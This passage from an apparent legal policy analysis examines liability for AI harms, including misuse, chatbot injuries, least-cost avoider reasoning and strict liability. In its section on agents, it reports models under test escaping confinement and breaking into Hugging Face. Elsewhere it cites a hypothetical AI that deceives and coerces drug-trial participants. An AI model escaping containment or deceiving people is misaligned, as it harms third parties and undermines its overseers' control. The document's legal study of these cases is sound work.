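Fruits and colleagues describe several cases to show that existing law can handle AI harms. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. A tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle allegations that it had programmed its recruiting software to reject older applicants. The Justice Department supported tenants who sued the screening company SafeRent. All three cases concerned a product the company sold or a system it used itself. None addresses whether the developer of a general-purpose model is liable for what another business, or a criminal, does with it.

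The proposed division between design and tort is unclear when a claim involves both. If the hospitalised hardware customer sued the model's developer for defective design, the claim would rest on state tort law, which the authors would preserve. But the customer would be asking a state court to hold that the developer should have designed the model differently, and the authors would forbid a state legislature to require that. They don't say whether they would treat the claim as tort or as design regulation.

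They want preemption language as broad as that of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this law blocked passengers' claims under Illinois's general consumer-fraud statute but let their contract claims proceed. If Congress wanted tort suits to survive, including those about design, a preemption law for AI would need an explicit exception for them.

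The authors also assert, without citing evidence, that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety", but they recommend safe harbours from agency enforcement for companies that follow specified testing and monitoring practices. This resembles the certified answer in the platform proposal, except that it would protect companies from regulators rather than from claims by injured people.

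### Misuse by third parties

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a short set of non-binding recommendations to Congress. Tran explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026) that one recommendation was to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers and users.

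Stout welcomed the framework the same day, saying in a statement from ICLE (2026) that it "largely gets the fundamentals right". He was clearer about misuse in April, in Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Ballard Spahr. Worried about small entrepreneurs, he said that a policy meant to help new companies should include clear safe harbours and "some restraint" in making developers pay for what third parties do with their systems. He had just listed unclear liability rules among the things that favour established companies with large legal teams, so he has extended the argument about rivals' costs to liability, if only in passing.

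"Some restraint" is milder than the White House proposal, but Stout didn't say whether he meant a cap on damages, a negligence standard or a safe harbour. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, replied that existing law often protects developers already. As he understood it, a developer is liable for what somebody else does with its product if it designed the product negligently and the harm was foreseeable. Bullock said he mostly agreed with Stout, and neither man discussed the difference further.

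The difference could matter greatly for the most capable models. Later in the podcast they discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had released it only to selected partners. Stout thought such models would let an ordinary man break into his wife's phone. He expected developers to delay releases and work more closely with government, but did not discuss whether the wife could recover damages. Under the standard Bullock described, she might have a claim against a developer that foresaw this use and released the model without reasonable safeguards. If the law barred all developer liability for third-party misuse, her only claim would be against her husband.

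Stout expects developers and deployers to answer for their own conduct. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that if a company puts a product on the market in a state and it harms children, that state's general child-protection laws should apply whether or not the product contains AI. He also discussed an allegation that Anthropic had quietly limited paying subscribers' access to its models' most intensive reasoning. If the allegation was true, he thought, the subscribers might have a claim under state law on unfair and deceptive practices, and a federal ban on state rules about AI design shouldn't prevent them from bringing it.

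Stout was pessimistic about Congress passing a broad moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a bill for a national framework. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require bipartisan compromise.

### The missing link to the platform paper

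Stout does not mention Section 230 or the least-cost avoider in the 2023, 2024 and October 2025 filings or in the podcast, and he raises strict liability only in the 2023 filing. No later text was found in which he applies any of these three ideas to AI, though one may exist. The closest text found is ICLE's September 2024 comments to NIST, which are unsigned.

It is therefore reasonable to infer that Stout would place liability for AI harms on whoever could prevent them most cheaply. He has worked with that principle for years, and when he says developers will treat dangerous answers as bugs, he assumes they can fix them. In the platform paper, he and his co-authors would hold a company liable for other people's wrongs if it failed to take reasonable steps against them. On AI, he has urged restraint in imposing that kind of liability without first asking whether the developer could have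 prevented the misuse more cheaply than anyone else.

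## Does the reasoning about platforms hold for AI developers?

The argument in ICLE's platform paper involves a wrongdoer, a victim and a company between them that could have prevented the harm. When somebody deliberately misuses a model, the developer is in much the same position as the platform. But a chatbot can also hurt the person using it, and an AI agent can do damage that no user requested. It still makes sense to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost in those cases, but the developer would be paying for what its own system did rather than for someone else's wrong.

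### A user misuses the model

In May 2026, Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the death of Tiru Chabba in a shooting at Florida State University. According to slides by the technology lawyer Gary Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and gave him information that he used to plan the attack, and that OpenAI had no proper means of passing dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. Her claims include negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment, which covers people who hand a dangerous object to someone unfit to have it. She has also sued the accused gunman.

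Joshi would have to prove all of this, but her case has the same structure as the platform paper's examples. The law can punish a gunman, but he probably can't compensate the family, and the threat of prison may not have deterred him. Under the platform proposal, a court would ask whether OpenAI should have known of the danger, had an opportunity to prevent it and failed to act. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the account.

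In his writing on AI, Stout leans instead towards pursuing the wrongdoer and sparing the maker of a tool with many lawful uses, as the Supreme Court spared Sony over its video recorder. But the only contact the Court found between Sony and its customers was the sale of the recorder, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, receives every message and can close an account at any time.

A model whose weights anyone can download is much more like a video recorder, because the developer can't see or stop what people do with their copies. In his 2024 filing, Stout told NTIA to assume that neither "open" nor "closed" development is inherently harmful, and called it arbitrary at best to write the distinction into regulation. The distinction still matters for liability, though, because the developer of an open model has to take its precautions before release, while a company that hosts its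 model can also act on what it learns afterwards.

Platforms often learn of an unlawful listing because someone reports it, but only the user and the developer see an AI chat. The developer would therefore need to monitor conversations itself, which intrudes on privacy. A developer worried about liability would also refuse lawful questions from novelists and hunters, much as platforms remove lawful posts to avoid liability, a problem known as collateral censorship. The platform proposal also requires evidence before discovery, which would be especially hard to provide in a case like Joshi's because most of the evidence would be on OpenAI's servers.

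### A chatbot harms its own user

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas.

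In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. As Rinkerman explains, she accepted that courts don't generally treat ideas or expression as products, but held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in the app itself. She drew on a Florida case about a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver, in which the court had treated Lyft's app the same way. She also held that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed against Google as the maker of a component. The same rule could apply to the developer behind the hardware store's chatbot.

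Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could test them. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the defendants also settled four related cases. In July, Rinkerman still described *Garcia* as settled, on largely undisclosed terms. The decision that a chatbot app can be a product therefore remains one trial judge's early ruling, which no appeals court has reviewed.

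The company's main arguments, as Rinkerman lists them, did not include Section 230, so *Garcia* offers little guidance on whether that law protects chatbots. Section 230 covers information "provided by another information content provider". A user who posts a libel on Facebook is that other provider, but a chatbot composes its own sentences. The statute also defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model wrote an answer looks at least partly responsible for it, even though a user prompted it.

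Scholars disagree about this, and The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises several of their views. Graham Ryan predicts that courts will refuse immunity where a generative system materially contributes to the content. Louis Shaheen reads Section 230 as protecting such systems, because their outputs stem from what users type. But Shaheen thinks this result is harmful and proposes making protection conditional on preventive measures. Stout and his co-authors propose something similar for platforms.

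If Shaheen's reading is right, the platform proposal could apply to AI developers almost unchanged, because they would have an immunity that Congress could make conditional on reasonable care. If Ryan is right, they have no immunity to give up. Adding the proposal's certified answer and early dismissals to AI law would then give developers a new privilege, whereas platforms would get those protections in exchange for a new duty.

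*Garcia* also shows that the least-cost avoider can depend on who has the information. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Parents can sometimes prevent this kind of harm easily, but not if only the company knows about the risk. Even an informed parent may be unable to prevent it, since Sewell got round his parents' confiscation of his phone.

No text was found in which Stout discusses *Garcia*. The closest is the 2023 passage in which he and his colleagues say that what matters to users is accountability for a malfunctioning product. That passage and his podcast remark that general child-protection laws should apply to AI products would both support letting a claim like Garcia's proceed.

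### An agent causes harm that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the developers had not anticipated this. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible and describes the known data loss as fairly benign.

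No customer had misused the models and no criminal had stolen them. OpenAI had built the system and was running it, so under a rule of pursuing the wrongdoer, either OpenAI is liable or nobody is. Hugging Face could have had stronger defences, but OpenAI alone decided how to confine the models and what they could reach.

Winning damages could still be hard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, while experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. In a negligence suit, a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen exactly how its agents would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, in the *Journal of Tort Law*, rejects that argument for putting responsibility in the wrong place. Courts have long required only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and a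 company testing agents that can hack could surely foresee hacking.

Product liability may be a worse fit, because OpenAI hadn't sold the product that did the damage to Hugging Face or anyone else. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, lists developers' internal use of their models among the areas where product liability has limited scope. Strict liability for dangerous activities doesn't depend on a sale. Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", a category that traditionally covers activities such as blasting with explosives. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

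Two of Stout's earlier positions look weaker after the breach. In 2023, Stout and colleagues criticised a proposed European rule that would have required a fresh assessment whenever a high-risk algorithm learned something its developers didn't expect. They called the capacity for unexpected discoveries one of AI's main strengths. In 2024, Stout objected that an executive order had singled out models that could evade human control through deception. He argued that the wording might cover almost any general-purpose system. He may have been right about that, but he also asked regulators to wait for tangible harm, and a break-in at another company is tangible harm. No text was found in which he discusses the breach.

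### Working out the least-cost avoider

An invented example shows how the answer can change. Suppose a hardware chain uses a model whose answers about dangerous chemicals cause expected harm of $1,000,000 a year there. The chain, as deployer, could spend $100,000 to check answers against its product list and prevent 70% of the harm. The developer could spend $200,000 on a filter that would prevent 80% but also block lawful uses worth $300,000, such as a chemistry teacher's questions.

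| Precaution | Harm prevented | Cost | Lawful uses lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's check | $700,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Developer's filter | $800,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer's filter, with no deployer and no lawful uses lost | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

The deployer is the least-cost avoider here, even though the developer can prevent more of the harm. Requiring the filter as well as the check would be wasteful. If the filter caught 80% of the $300,000 of harm that the check misses, it would prevent another $240,000 of harm but cost a total of $500,000.

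The developer becomes the least-cost avoider if the example has no deployer and no lost lawful uses, as when agents escape during a test and nobody has a legitimate use for the escape. The filter then yields a net gain of $600,000. Removing the deployer alone would still make the developer the least-cost avoider, because the filter would be the only precaution left and would yield a net gain of $300,000. Avoiding the loss of lawful uses adds the other $300,000.

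An article in Lawfare treats the developer as generally the least-cost avoider for AI agents, because the developer controls the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. That is a sensible starting point, but the hardware chain shows why it can't be a fixed rule. The example also leaves out litigation and error costs, which the platform paper's cost test includes. Another $300,000 in these costs would eliminate the filter's gain in the second row.

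### What strict liability adds

The developer should install the filter, but that doesn't settle whether it should pay for the $200,000 of harm a year that remains in the last row. As with the store's filter for chemical-safety questions, either rule would lead the developer to take the precaution, but only strict liability would make it pay for the remaining harm.

Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to do less of a risky activity. Suppose it earns $150,000 a year from the activity after paying for the filter. Under negligence it would carry on, even though the activity does more harm than the developer earns. Under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $50,000 a year, so it would cut back or stop. Negligence seldom has this effect, because courts usually ask how carefully a company did something and seldom whether it should have done less of it.

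Whether stopping is a good result depends on benefits the developer doesn't collect. If other people gained $100,000 a year from the activity without paying for it, the total benefit would be $250,000, and strict liability would end a worthwhile activity. Strict liability also brings more claims and gives potential victims less reason to protect themselves if they expect full compensation.

In the law-and-economics analysis *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that the special problems arise in very complex systems and systems that greatly benefit outsiders. He proposes adjusting existing law, for example by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring strict liability. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also reject a single rule. They would use negligence, product liability,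 strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm.

### How much should developers pay?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for wider developer liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He starts from the fact that developers don't bear most of the risks they create. He favours strict liability because negligence only requires established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to look for better methods.

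Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company ran such a risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Each participant would receive

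0.002 × $1 trillion ÷ 100 = $20 million

on top of the $100,000. Weil acknowledges that American law normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that courts resist large multiples. This one is 200 to 1, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above single-digit ratios will be constitutional. The result also depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well. If the jury had put the chance at 0.02%, each award would fall to $2 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and make them earlier, before any system has failed.

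He also admits that his scheme fails if catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. After the summer's incidents, he returned to the subject in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), which calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

Stout's 2023 suggestion that NTIA study strict liability gives Weil some support. Weil's proposed punitive damages are harder to reconcile with the 2024 filing, in which Stout asks policymakers to act on observed harm and demand solid evidence first. The awards would follow a real injury, but nearly all the money would be for a disaster that didn't happen. Stout also quotes two colleagues, Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, on the economist Ronald Coase's point that society has to decide how much social cost it is willing to bear.

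Ketan Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, gives a qualified defence of negligence. His main objection to strict liability is that a developer collects only part of the value of its model's good uses, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage development that is worthwhile overall. The same model may help with medical research, write software and assist a criminal. Weil's answer is to subsidise the valuable work directly through grants, tax credits or prizes, and let developers pay for the harm. This is better targeted in principle, but it needs a government that can identify the valuable work and will fund it.

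Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways. Courts would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would adopt a "malfunction doctrine", under which a plaintiff could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime, or was clearly less safe than people were entitled to expect. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim wouldn't first have to find out which safeguard had failed.

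This is probably the position closest to Stout's. In his 2024 filing, he approves of the Hand formula's case-by-case approach, and ICLE's 2021 summary of the platform plan favours reasonable care because courts can adapt it as technology changes. The malfunction doctrine would also suit the 2023 paper's emphasis on accountability when products go wrong. Ramakrishnan differs from Stout in fearing that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, so he calls for strong regulation in advance. Stout's nearest answer is the regulatory sandbox, in which developers test systems under official supervision before wider release. A sandbox might reveal some problems, but a developer with something to hide could decline to enter one unless the law required it.

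Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would remove fault from the question for physical injuries. In a 2026 article, Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that manufacturers and deployers bear the cost of all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems. He sets three conditions:

- The company is the cheapest party to deter.
- Consumers can't realistically be deterred, partly because their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products.
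- The remaining risk consists of separate accidents that a company can insure against and include in its price.

Logue would put this into a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefit schedules and no state tort claims for the injuries it covers. He wouldn't extend it to financial advice, because a market crash hurts everyone at once and no insurer can spread the loss. The scheme also wouldn't cover the Hugging Face breach, since nobody was physically hurt.

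Stout does not appear to address a no-fault scheme in his texts. His October 2025 filing with Fruits and Sperry supports preserving state tort law, which Logue would displace for these injuries. An aside in Stout's 2024 filing is relevant to Logue's second condition. Stout cites the claim that seatbelt laws led people to drive more riskily, as evidence that individuals respond to incentives. He was discussing open-source developers, but if users also respond to incentives, some of them can be deterred, and guaranteed compensation might make them less careful.

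In *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models providers that sell the same AI service to ordinary productive users, attackers and defenders. Liability raises the price for everyone. If a gang and the company it targets both use less AI in response, the gang's chance of success stays the same, but the two sides waste less on fighting each other. But a company that expects compensation spends less on defence, which makes attacks more profitable. Higher prices also drive away some productive users.

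The best level of liability balances these effects. With access for attackers and defenders held fixed, a monopoly provider should sometimes face partial liability but never full liability, as long as the service is worth providing. With enough productive users, the best level can be zero. These results come from a theoretical model, so a court can't use them to decide what percentage to award. But they show that making the provider pay for all the harm isn't always efficient, even when its service contributed to the attack.

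In the 2024 filing, Stout objects to the label "dual use" because it fits virtually any tool, including encryption. None of his texts found for this report proposes partial liability, though his 2026 call for "some restraint" over third-party misuse is compatible with it. Stout expects developers to fix dangerous behaviour because the market punishes them for it, as it punished Google over Gemini. Gans's results on guardrails are harder to reconcile with this view. In his model, when safeguards can block attackers without hurting productive users, strong competition gives each provider a reason to remove its own unless liability is high enough. A rule requiring every provider to keep its safeguards would make liability redundant in the model, but Stout has generally resisted this kind of advance regulation.
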